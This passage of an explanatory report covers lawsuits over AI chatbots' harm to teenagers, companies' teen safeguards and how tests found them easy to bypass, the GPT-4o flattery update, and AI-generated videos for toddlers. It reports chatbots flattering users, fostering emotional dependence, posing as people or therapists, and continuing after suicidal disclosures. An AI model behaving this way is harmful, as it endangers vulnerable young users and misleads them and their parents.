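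Some of the 33 cases involve adults, but a recent one concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, months after OpenAI added safeguards in response to the Raines' lawsuit. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death and continued the conversation after he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count alone is weak evidence, since any long discussion of ancient ethics would use those words. The alleged failure to respond properly to a direct question about suicide is much more serious.

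### The states' lawsuits

In early 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over a chatbot when it filed a lawsuit against Character Technologies. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the state alleges the app's human-like design and weak safeguards harmed minors physically and mentally, and is suing under consumer protection and privacy laws. New Mexico's August order against Meta requires safeguards for chatbots, but that case was mainly about social media.

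Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers when it wasn't. The state says that ChatGPT imitates compassion so that OpenAI can gather data from minors, that some of these minors are now addicted to it, and that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use it. The state also objects that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, drew users in by simulating a personal connection. Besides deceptive practices, Florida alleges a public nuisance, the same theory that New Mexico used against Meta.

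On 12 June New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers how the company keeps users engaged, how ChatGPT treats minors, and the chatbot's sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

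On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share outside lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They cite the app's age ratings of 12 and 13, safeguards that users can easily get round, and rushed testing. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Some complaints also cover matters well beyond teenagers' use, including bad tax advice and AI agents that break into computers.

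OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and it wants to work with the states on policies for all AI companies. Its protections may lead the industry now, but the reply doesn't address the claim that earlier assurances to parents were false.

A state that sues OpenAI over deceptive marketing has an easier task than a bereaved family, because it generally has to show that the company's assurances were misleading, rather than that ChatGPT caused a particular death. With Florida's case, courts in nine states will now consider similar claims against OpenAI, and they may well reach different conclusions.

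### Old claims and new ones

Many of the lawyers in the chatbot cases have also worked on social media cases. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents people suing Meta and other platforms, helped file Garcia's lawsuit and many of those against OpenAI. The law firm of Mark Lanier, who represented Kaley against Meta and Google, also signed the petition to group the OpenAI cases. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the lawsuits as an attempt to apply familiar legal doctrines to a new situation. The first four claims in the table below come from the social media cases, and the last three are new. All the chatbot entries are allegations.

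| Claim | In the social media cases | In the chatbot cases |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Infinite scroll and autoplay kept Kaley on the apps | Character.AI had no age checks and gave characters human mannerisms |
| Failure to warn | Kaley's mother learned of the dangers too late | Garcia would have kept Sewell off the app had she known |
| Deceptive safety claims | Meta misled families about the risks | OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
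| Features that prolong use | Notifications and like counts brought teenagers back | Memory, flattery and follow-up questions kept users talking |
| The product's own words | Other people wrote the posts | Replies encouraged suicide or failed to discourage it |
| Imitation of a person | No close equivalent | Characters insisted they were real people or therapists |
| Failure to end a dangerous conversation | No close equivalent | ChatGPT kept replying after messages had raised self-harm flags |

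The claim about prolonged use has changed most between the social media lawsuits and the chatbot lawsuits. Autoplay works the same way for everyone, whereas the plaintiffs say chatbots hold users by adapting to each of them. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that a chatbot's memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, another case in the California group, concerns the death of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. It alleges that OpenAI designed the model to mirror emotions and ask follow-up questions in order to prolong use. Follow-up questions are easy to find in a transcript, but plaintiffs will need internal records to show why a company's model asks them. Training on ratings from people who like attentive replies could produce the same behavior even if nobody intended to lengthen sessions.

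The claim about ending conversations is the least settled. A chatbot that stops replying can't do further harm with its messages, but it may leave a distressed teenager alone. The safer response might be to stay in the conversation, refuse anything dangerous and bring in a parent or a crisis counsellor. To win on this claim, a family would have to persuade a jury that an alternative like this was available and would probably have helped.

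### Why Section 230 may protect chatbots less

Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provided, such as an Instagram user's post. Under the law, anyone who helps create content, even in part, counts as a provider of it, and OpenAI's own model composes ChatGPT's replies. A user prompts the reply, and the model learned from other people's writing, but none of those people wrote the reply that a family is suing over.

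A chatbot company would have a better argument if its product had quoted a web page word for word. Character.AI might also point out that users create many of its characters, though Garcia alleged that these characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data. In November 2025, the families' lawyers petitioned to group the OpenAI cases and noted "a paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots, so any prediction is uncertain.

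Kaley's lawyers sued over design features largely because Section 230 would have blocked a lawsuit over posts. Section 230 may not block a family's lawsuit over what a chatbot wrote, but the family has other reasons to focus on design. Courts don't treat words as products, and the First Amendment may protect them.

The more firmly a company claims a chatbot's output as its own speech, the harder it becomes to argue that someone else provided it. Goldman suggests this is why the defendants in Garcia's case emphasised their users' right to receive speech, which let them avoid saying who had published it.

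### Why cause is still hard to prove

Chatbot cases have much better records than Kaley's case did. Nobody could reconstruct every post she saw over a decade, but a transcript can show what a teenager wrote, what the chatbot replied and when, so a jury can see whether a reply discouraged him from talking to his mother.

A court can't observe what Adam would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI argues that his suicidal thoughts came first, much as Meta argued that Kaley's troubles began at home. Both arguments are weak because a vulnerable teenager can also be the one a product harms most. If a company knows that such teenagers use its chatbot, it has more reason to be careful. But a teenager's existing vulnerability does make it harder to tell how much difference the chatbot made.

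Records kept by other people may not show what caused a teenager's problems. Sewell's therapist, who didn't know about Character.AI, attributed his problems to social media. The therapist may have been partly right, or may have blamed social media because it was the only technology anyone had mentioned.

The number of lawsuits doesn't show whether chatbots raise or lower teenagers' overall risk of suicide. ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide in any year even if it had no effect on them, and their families would find painful conversations on their phones. Comparing similar teenagers with and without access could show the overall effect, but no court has such a study. Even a study that found no average effect wouldn't rule out harm to a particular teenager.

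### What lawyers advise, and the case against restriction

Lawyers who advise companies already treat these cases as a warning. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) tells every AI developer to watch the California cases closely, and Bloomberg Law's article on Kentucky advises companies with chatbots to reassess their risks across the business. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that if courts decide a chatbot is a product, a well-developed body of law on defective designs and inadequate warnings will apply to it.

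A company is in a much better position under that law if it can show what it tested before release, which problems it found and why it judged the product safe enough for teenagers. For chatbots, those tests should include long conversations, because a model that handles one alarming message well may do worse after months of messages and saved memories. Warnings need to reach parents as well as users, and to name the actual risk. Parents who read only that ChatGPT can make mistakes wouldn't learn that their child might confide in it instead of them.

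Records can also count against a company, as Meta's internal research did. If OpenAI's systems flagged Adam's messages as often as his family alleges, the flags are evidence that the company could have known he was in danger. A company could avoid creating such evidence by never scanning for self-harm, but that would be a terrible reason not to scan.

Free speech groups fear that liability will make chatbots less useful and less free. After Conway's ruling, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) supported an immediate appeal. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that if the First Amendment doesn't protect a chatbot's output, the government will have almost unlimited power over what AI may tell people. It added that private plaintiffs could use costly, unpredictable lawsuits to make developers remove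 ideas the plaintiffs dislike.

This danger is more serious for some legal claims than for others. A company can stop its characters from insisting that they are human or licensed therapists without removing any ideas. It can also add age checks or drop follow-up questions late at night, although age checks reduce privacy. Liability for discussing suicide at all would be far more restrictive, because the easiest way to avoid it is to refuse the subject to every teenager, including one writing an essay on *Hamlet* or one who has told nobody else how he feels.

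## How AI companies have changed their chatbots for teenagers

Character.AI no longer lets teenagers chat freely with its characters, OpenAI has built a separate mode of ChatGPT for them, and Anthropic doesn't allow them to use its chatbot. Most of these changes came after the families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine sued. Several address problems also seen on social media, but independent tests so far suggest that some work much less well than parents would assume.

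| Company | Minimum age | What under-18s get |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 13 | Stories, videos and streams with characters, but no open-ended chat |
| OpenAI | 13 | ChatGPT for Teens, with optional controls for parents |
| Meta | 13 | The Meta AI assistant (Meta announced a suspension of AI characters in January 2026) |
| Google | 13, or younger with an account a parent manages | Gemini with extra filters |
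| Anthropic | 18 | No access to its chatbot, Claude |

### Character.AI ended open-ended chat

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that by 25 November users under 18 would no longer be able to hold open-ended conversations with its characters. According to Fortune (2025), the company limited them to two hours a day in the meantime and planned to lower that limit gradually.

The main replacement is a format called Stories, in which the user chooses how the characters and plot develop. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that teenagers can also make videos and streams with characters, and that parents can get reports on their child's activity.

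This is the most drastic change any of these companies has made to an existing product. With a time limit of two hours a day, a lonely 14-year-old could still have confided in a character. Choosing between plot turns gives her much less opportunity to do so. However, TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the format as an effort to keep teenagers on the site.

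The ban also depends on knowing which users are teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks as soon as the company announced the ban.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". This is weak evidence that protecting teenagers is bad for business, though other companies may conclude that it is. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that state attorneys general count 2.1 million minors' accounts among the company's 21 million American ones. Losing a tenth of its accounts would hurt any company, especially if those users were unusually active, but Character.AI had also faced lawsuits over what happened before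 the ban. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the bankruptcy papers, the company was still losing a great deal of money after making the product worse for users.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition has won the auction for the Character.ai platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) includes a promise that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer. But if a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the age checks missed her, her chats would presumably be transferred along with adults' chats.

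### How ChatGPT decides who is a teenager

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and age prediction in January 2026. On 18 August 2026, it combined them with newer features in a mode called ChatGPT for Teens. The mode switches on automatically for anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17, or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

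Age prediction is meant to catch teenagers who lie about their birthday, as many did on Instagram. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the software uses the account's age, the times of day its owner is active, changes in usage over time and the user's stated age. Adults wrongly classified as teenagers can prove their age with a selfie. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure, but the announcement gives no error rate for missed teenagers or wrongly restricted adults.

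The most thorough independent test is *ChatGPT for Teens*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some told ChatGPT outright that they were 13. It acknowledged their age in its replies, but it moved none of the accounts to the teenage version.

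The institute didn't test enough accounts to estimate an error rate. If it tested five, a system that recognised 40% of teenagers within a week would still miss all five about 8% of the time. New accounts also offer little history to analyse. But OpenAI promises to err on the side of safety when it is unsure of a user's age, and a user writing that she is 13 seems as clear a signal as the software could need.

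### Alerts to parents and help in a crisis

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive alerts about possible suicide, self-harm, violence or eating disorders. They can't read the conversations. In February 2026 Meta announced similar alerts for Instagram, which notify parents who use its supervision tools when their teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm. A chatbot's alerts can draw on more information than searches provide, because a teenager may tell it things she has told nobody else.

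The institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and had testers explicitly discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parent got an alert. In separate tests lasting weeks, parents received four alerts in all, two of them before the August launch. One of these early alerts arrived three days after the first serious disclosure. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any single conversation is.

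OpenAI disputes this. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the tests may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, because they take about three hours to start working on a newly linked account. That is a serious flaw in the test, and the institute concedes that it affected some of its accounts, but the accounts it didn't affect also produced no alerts. OpenAI had not told parents about the delay, and added it to its help pages only after seeing the results. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, which gives the group little reason to be harsher than the evidence warrants.

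More alerts wouldn't always be better. One teenager the testers invented lived with an abusive father, who would have received the alert.

The institute had tested ChatGPT with the same prompts in the weeks before the launch, so it could compare the two versions. Child psychiatrists picked out 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
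|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| A question at the end | 28% | 2% |

About 20 fewer replies out of 201 referred the user to a hotline. Only about six fewer offered resources of any kind, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model over the summer, so the teenage mode may not have caused either drop. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT refused to help one supposed 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother.

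The disappearance of questions is the most interesting result, because lawsuits accuse OpenAI of using follow-up questions to prolong conversations. Removing them looks like a way to make ChatGPT less engaging, but many had been safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint or had taken anything, and ChatGPT still ended replies with offers to keep talking. A better rule would distinguish questions that help assess danger from invitations to keep talking.

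### Breaks, Quiet Hours and friendly talk

ChatGPT for Teens suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Like the pauses Meta agreed to for Instagram, the reminder is meant to restore a stopping point. But testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. This suggests that the timer restarts with each new chat, so a teenager who often starts new chats might never see a reminder. Even if the reminder worked, it would reach few teenagers, since those who use AI on a given day average about an hour.

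Quiet Hours are stricter and protect sleep, which is probably the most useful thing a time restriction can do. The institute found that they shut the app, but that a teenager could get back in by changing her phone's time zone. Enforcing the parent's time zone would fix that.

The rules on friendly talk matter more for emotional dependence. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ChatGPT shouldn't use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. In the tests, it refused all explicit requests for romantic or sexual role-play but was less consistent about friendship. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to it too much, ChatGPT answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When asked whether they could talk all night, it agreed and added a note about sleep. On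 168 prompts about relationships and growing up, its replies were mostly the same as before the launch.

The adult trials suggest that warmth has modest effects, but Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advises the institute, thinks teenagers are more susceptible. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes her arguing that feeling understood is especially rewarding at their age, and that an agreeable chatbot is easier to talk to than friends or family. OpenAI could reduce the warmth without making ChatGPT much less helpful, since young people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues didn't find the affectionate version of a chatbot significantly more helpful.

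ChatGPT for Teens also includes Study Mode, which guides students through homework instead of doing it for them. Parents can make it the default at certain hours. Teenagers could bypass it by deleting a short prefix from their message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment in the tests.

### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta announced new limits on teenagers' use of its chatbots after a scandal in August 2025. Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls* reports that an internal policy had permitted the company's chatbot to have sexual conversations with children, a rule Meta says it has since changed. In October, Meta promised that parents would be able to block AI characters. In January 2026, it announced that teenagers would lose access to the characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use Meta AI, its general assistant.

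Separating characters from assistants makes sense, because companies design characters for users to talk to as people. But the tests of ChatGPT show that a general assistant can also end up talking like a friend, so this separation protects only some of the teenagers at risk of emotional dependence.

Google offers Gemini to teenagers and, through parent-managed accounts, to younger children. Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both versions "High Risk". The testers found that both versions missed signs of serious mental illness and seemed to be the adult product with filters added. Google may well have improved them in the 15 months since.

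Anthropic requires users of Claude to be 18. It disables accounts whose owners say they are younger, and said in late 2025 that it was developing software to detect subtler signs that a user is underage. A company with an adults-only rule doesn't have to design a product for teenagers, but teenagers who get past the rule use the adult version without parental controls. Instagram's minimum age of 13 did not stop Kaley from joining at 9 or 11.

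### How companies earn money from chatbots

A company that charges a flat subscription has no direct reason to lengthen conversations, but it wants people to stay subscribed, and users attached to a chatbot are less likely to cancel. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, an especially warm model, in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because so many users objected.

That month OpenAI also set out its aims for ChatGPT, saying that it doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people have done what they came to do. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. Return visits are a standard target of engagement optimisation. They can reflect usefulness, but they also increase when a teenager comes back every night because she has nobody else to talk to.

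Competition makes usage figures harder to ignore. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff of intense competitive pressure and circulated a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Even if a company doesn't reward long sessions, a goal like this can lead it to favour whatever brings people back.

Advertising strengthens the incentive to keep people chatting. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, on free and cheaper accounts. It promised not to optimise for time spent. Anthropic said around the same time that Claude would remain free of advertising.

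OpenAI's help pages say teenagers won't see advertisements, and the institute found none on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds. However, ChatGPT often recommended products to those accounts, with photos, prices and links. The institute also points out that OpenAI's legal terms contain no binding promise not to advertise to minors, and that teenagers on adult accounts can receive advertisements. Whether those teenagers see advertisements therefore depends on age prediction, which did not identify any teenagers in the institute's tests.

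OpenAI has a commercial reason to improve its age prediction. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* describes reliable age checks as necessary before the company gives adults access to some content it used to restrict. That should make OpenAI want to keep teenagers out of the adult version, but it also gives the company more to lose when it restricts an adult by mistake.

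### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, using training that gave too much weight to users' approval. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and within four days OpenAI was restoring the previous version.

Explaining what went wrong, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

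As a simplified example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.3, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.95 to 0.87. If the weight on approval rises to 0.8, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.32 to 1.20. A company can therefore produce a flattering chatbot without anyone intending to, just as Instagram can show a 14-year-old more dieting videos without anyone there wanting it to.

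In OpenAI's tests before the release, users liked the new version, and The New York Times reported that they were also more likely to come back each day. Some expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the good test results, a decision it later called wrong.

The episode is the clearest evidence that a general-purpose chatbot can drift towards the failings of a social media feed. It is also somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI reversed the change within days and published an explanation. But the flattery was blatant, and a milder version might have pleased users just as much without drawing complaints.

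OpenAI still appears to collect this kind of data from teenagers in distress. In one of the institute's simulated conversations, a teenager said she hadn't slept for four nights and was hearing voices, and ChatGPT asked which of two replies she preferred. A person in that state is a poor judge of which reply is good for her, so OpenAI should leave such conversations out of its comparisons. OpenAI also trains its models on teenagers' chats unless the teenagers or their parents opt out.

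### What professional bodies recommend

Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general who sits on Common Sense Media's board, has warned of "making the same mistakes with AI that we made with social media".

The American Psychological Association made a similar point in a June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents. It asked developers to:

- build boundaries into simulated relationships, since teenagers are less likely than adults to question a chatbot's intentions
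- give under-18s suitable default settings for privacy, content and the amount of interaction
- test products rigorously and keep people involved in overseeing them
- protect teenagers' data and likenesses

Social media provides good evidence for emphasizing defaults, since most young teenagers kept Instagram's restrictive settings. Far fewer families use features that parents must set up. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the Youth AI Safety Institute says experience with social media shows that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. ChatGPT's alerts have this weakness because they require a linked account, which a teenager can unlink at any time.

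The institute's own, more specific recommendations include putting a time on each alert, bringing back safety questions for serious disclosures, and steering teenagers who are attached to ChatGPT towards other people. It also wants companies to give independent researchers data and access before a release. That may be the most valuable request, because almost every figure in this section on how well the safeguards work comes from one organisation's tests.

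### What teenagers lose when companies cut them off

The institute goes much further than these repairs and wants OpenAI to keep under-18s off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safeguards work. One objection is that some teenagers would lose help they value. Common Sense Media found in 2026 that 37% of tweens and teenagers had used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems, and many who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody else. Teenagers who lose ChatGPT may keep their problems to themselves or turn to a companion app with no safeguards, rather than talk to a counsellor.

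The counterargument is that help which fails in an emergency can be worse than none, because it reassures the teenager and her parents. This is a good argument against advertising alerts that don't arrive, but a weaker one for a complete ban. ChatGPT encouraged the supposed 13-year-old to talk to a trusted adult in 94% of the replies where it mattered, and nobody has compared that with what teenagers would do without ChatGPT. A ban would also take homework help away from millions of teenagers who never confide in it.

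The case for Character.AI's narrower ban is stronger. Teenagers lost the feature most likely to cause emotional dependence but could still write stories with characters and get advice elsewhere. Some welcomed the change. *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes one user who claimed to be a teenager and was angry about the ban but "also so happy because now I can do other things". People who post comments aren't typical, and the most distressed users may not have posted. The month of falling time limits was sensible for them, because suddenly losing a companion is hardest on those who depend on it most.

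## Feeds and videos made by AI for young viewers

Some AI products are much more like TikTok than like a chatbot. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making such videos and scrolling through other people's. OpenAI designed Sora with the faults of earlier feeds in mind, then closed it within seven months for reasons unrelated to those faults. AI-generated videos have also spread on YouTube, where the audience includes toddlers.

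### How Sora chose videos and restricted teenagers

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), said concerns about "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation" were "top of mind". In *Sora 2*, Altman imagined everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed". RL, or reinforcement learning, adjusts a system by trial and error to raise a score. If that score were viewing time, the result would be an extreme form of engagement optimisation.

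OpenAI said it wasn't optimising Sora's feed for time spent. By default, the app favoured videos from people the user followed or interacted with, and videos likely to inspire users to make their own. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists the data it could use, including views, likes, comments and remixes (new versions of someone else's video). Instagram ranks posts using similar data. If OpenAI's account is accurate, Sora differed in how much weight it gave each kind of data, with a lot on remixing and little or none on viewing time. But OpenAI didn't publish the weights, so outsiders couldn't check.

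Sora could also use a person's ChatGPT history to choose which videos to show them, unless they turned that off. A teenager who had asked ChatGPT about losing weight might have seen videos about weight loss, although OpenAI said it kept unhealthy dieting and criticism of people's appearance out of the feed.

Sora's users could tell the feed in ordinary words what they wanted to see, and the app asked them from time to time about their wellbeing. Altman said that if people really wanted to scroll and be angry, Sora would help with that too. Giving people what they ask for may be fair to an adult, but it's a poor rule for compulsive use, because people often later regret what they asked for.

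Teenagers had a default limit on how many videos they could see in the feed each day, according to the launch announcement, which didn't give the number. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published the same day, describes a limit on continuous scrolling instead. A scrolling limit could be much looser, because a teenager might only have to take a break before watching more. Parents could lift the limit, turn off personalisation and block direct messages. Adults couldn't start a conversation with a teenager, and the app didn't recommend teenagers' profiles to adults.

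Sora also let people record their face and voice so that friends could put them in videos. Each person decided who could use this likeness, and could withdraw permission or delete any video that included it. Teenagers had stricter settings. However, Common Sense Media found that users could easily get round the measures meant to prevent downloads of these videos, so a copy could stay on a classmate's phone after the person in it withdrew permission. The testers also got Sora to make cheerful videos about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, with no crisis resources.

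By March 2026, users could also make videos from photos of family and friends if they stated that the people in them had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). This relied on uploaders being honest, and a bully could lie about consent. OpenAI applied its strictest limits to photos of children, which presumably prevented the worst videos but not every humiliating one.

Vibes started as a feed inside the Meta AI app where people could scroll, remix and share AI-generated clips, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). It's less clear how Meta ranked the clips or what limits it set for teenagers. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* argues that Meta was aiming at the large majority of users who only watch, and OpenAI at the smaller group who edit and share. If so, Vibes was closer to the feeds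 that worry parents. Meta's settlement with the states may not cover Vibes, because the settlement has an exclusion for AI products.

### Why Sora closed

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026 and shut the app on 26 April. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and save computing power. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the app grew to about a million users, fell to about 500,000 and cost roughly $1 million a day. OpenAI also faced copyright problems, worried that low-quality videos would hurt its brand, and needed the computing power to compete with Anthropic.

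Altman had promised to change Sora, or if necessary close it, unless most users looking back over six months felt it had improved their lives. OpenAI announced the closure six days before any member of the public could have used the app for that long. The closure therefore doesn't show whether Sora passed that test, or whether a feed that favours making videos is healthier for teenagers than one that favours watching them.

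Meta was more optimistic about its own feed, Vibes. In February 2026 it cited "strong early traction" and began testing Vibes as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform* noted that Vibes still seemed to be running when OpenAI announced Sora's closure. The status of Vibes in December is unclear.

### AI-generated videos for toddlers

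A children's cartoon used to require writers, artists, voice actors and editors. *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (张, 2026) explains that a language model can now write the script, other models can generate the pictures, voices and music, and software can upload the result. The article cites the Spanish newspaper El País on a YouTube channel that had posted more than 4,000 road safety videos since April 2025, roughly ten a day. In one road safety cartoon, two children cross a street and one turns into a balloon and floats away.

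Critics call these cheap, mass-produced videos "AI slop". The channels try out different thumbnails, characters and images, and keep whatever gets the most views. Some also post tutorials on how to make money the same way. In the Brookings Institution's panel discussion *Behind the Screen* (2026), the paediatrician Jenny Radesky shows typical results: explosions of ice cream, sparkles, eggs with a surprise inside, and a horse with two arms as well as four legs. Many of the videos include the alphabet, which lets the channels call them educational.

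Several tests have counted how often platforms recommend AI-generated videos.

| Test | Where it started | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, early 2026 | YouTube Shorts, after one CoComelon video | More than 40% of videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals |
| Kapwing, 2025 | A new YouTube account | About 20% of videos were AI slop |
| Kapwing, June 2026 | A new TikTok account | 59% of videos were AI slop |

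The first figure needs the most caution because it comes from a single 15-minute session, according to the full article, republished in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026). At the Brookings event, Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, cited it as if it described what generally follows popular preschool shows. The newspaper that first published the article reviewed more than 1,000 videos over several weeks, so it had good evidence that the problem was widespread, but it gave no average across its sessions.

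Southern (2026) reports in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* that Kapwing, a video-editing company, tested TikTok with a fresh account, which has no viewing history for the software to use. The company also found 278 channels devoted to AI slop, with a combined 63 billion views, but only some of their videos target children. Kapwing's figures don't come from children's accounts, and none of these tests measured what a sample of children watched.

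YouTube recommended unsuitable videos to children before AI made such videos cheap to produce. Mostafavi's *Children often exposed to problematic clickbait during YouTube searches* describes a study in which researchers searched for terms popular with children, such as "Minecraft", and collected 2,880 thumbnails of recommended videos. Many thumbnails used violent or frightening images as clickbait.

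### What developmental researchers worry about

Young children have little control over their attention, so anything bright and new attracts them. Radesky thinks AI-generated videos exploit this without giving children a story to follow, and may get them used to watching passively. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, says short videos usually move too fast and have too little plot for children under five. Her colleague McCall Booth worries that children who grow up with realistic-looking videos of impossible events may find it harder to recognise fakes later. Franz is similarly concerned about cartoons in which balls teleport or a wolf hatches from an egg, since preschoolers are still learning how objects and animals behave.

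These are predictions from what researchers know about young children in general. Barr says there aren't many studies of how short videos affect them, let alone AI-generated ones. Radesky cites research linking high-quality programmes to better language skills, and low-quality ones to behaviour and sleep problems. But parents who choose *Sesame Street* may also read to their children more, and parents of a child who sleeps badly may be too tired to choose programmes carefully.

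Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who now makes AI-generated children's videos full time, pointed out to the New York Times that television and other YouTube channels rely on visual effects too. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive on the Brookings panel, also thinks the purpose of a video matters more than whether AI made it. His colleagues at PBS tested unfinished programmes on children and changed whatever confused them. The AI channels also test their videos on children, but they measure how many views a video gets rather than whether children understand it.

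### How YouTube has responded

YouTube requires creators to label realistic AI-generated videos but not animated ones, and most of what toddlers see is animated. After the New York Times sent YouTube five channels as examples, YouTube stopped them from earning advertising revenue and removed them from YouTube Kids, its app for children. In April, Fairplay organised a letter in which more than 200 organisations and experts asked YouTube and Google to act. The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, according to Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026).

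*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June YouTube had closed 16 channels with 4.7 billion views and was testing surveys that ask viewers to flag AI slop. Some creators who make their own videos without showing their faces complained that the crackdown had hurt them too. Surveys are also poorly suited to very young viewers, because a two-year-old can't answer one and her parents may not have seen the video. YouTube still allows AI-generated videos, but its rules deny payment to some creators, according to *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026). Denying payment weakens the motive for mass production, but YouTube must first identify the channel, and new channels cost almost nothing to start.

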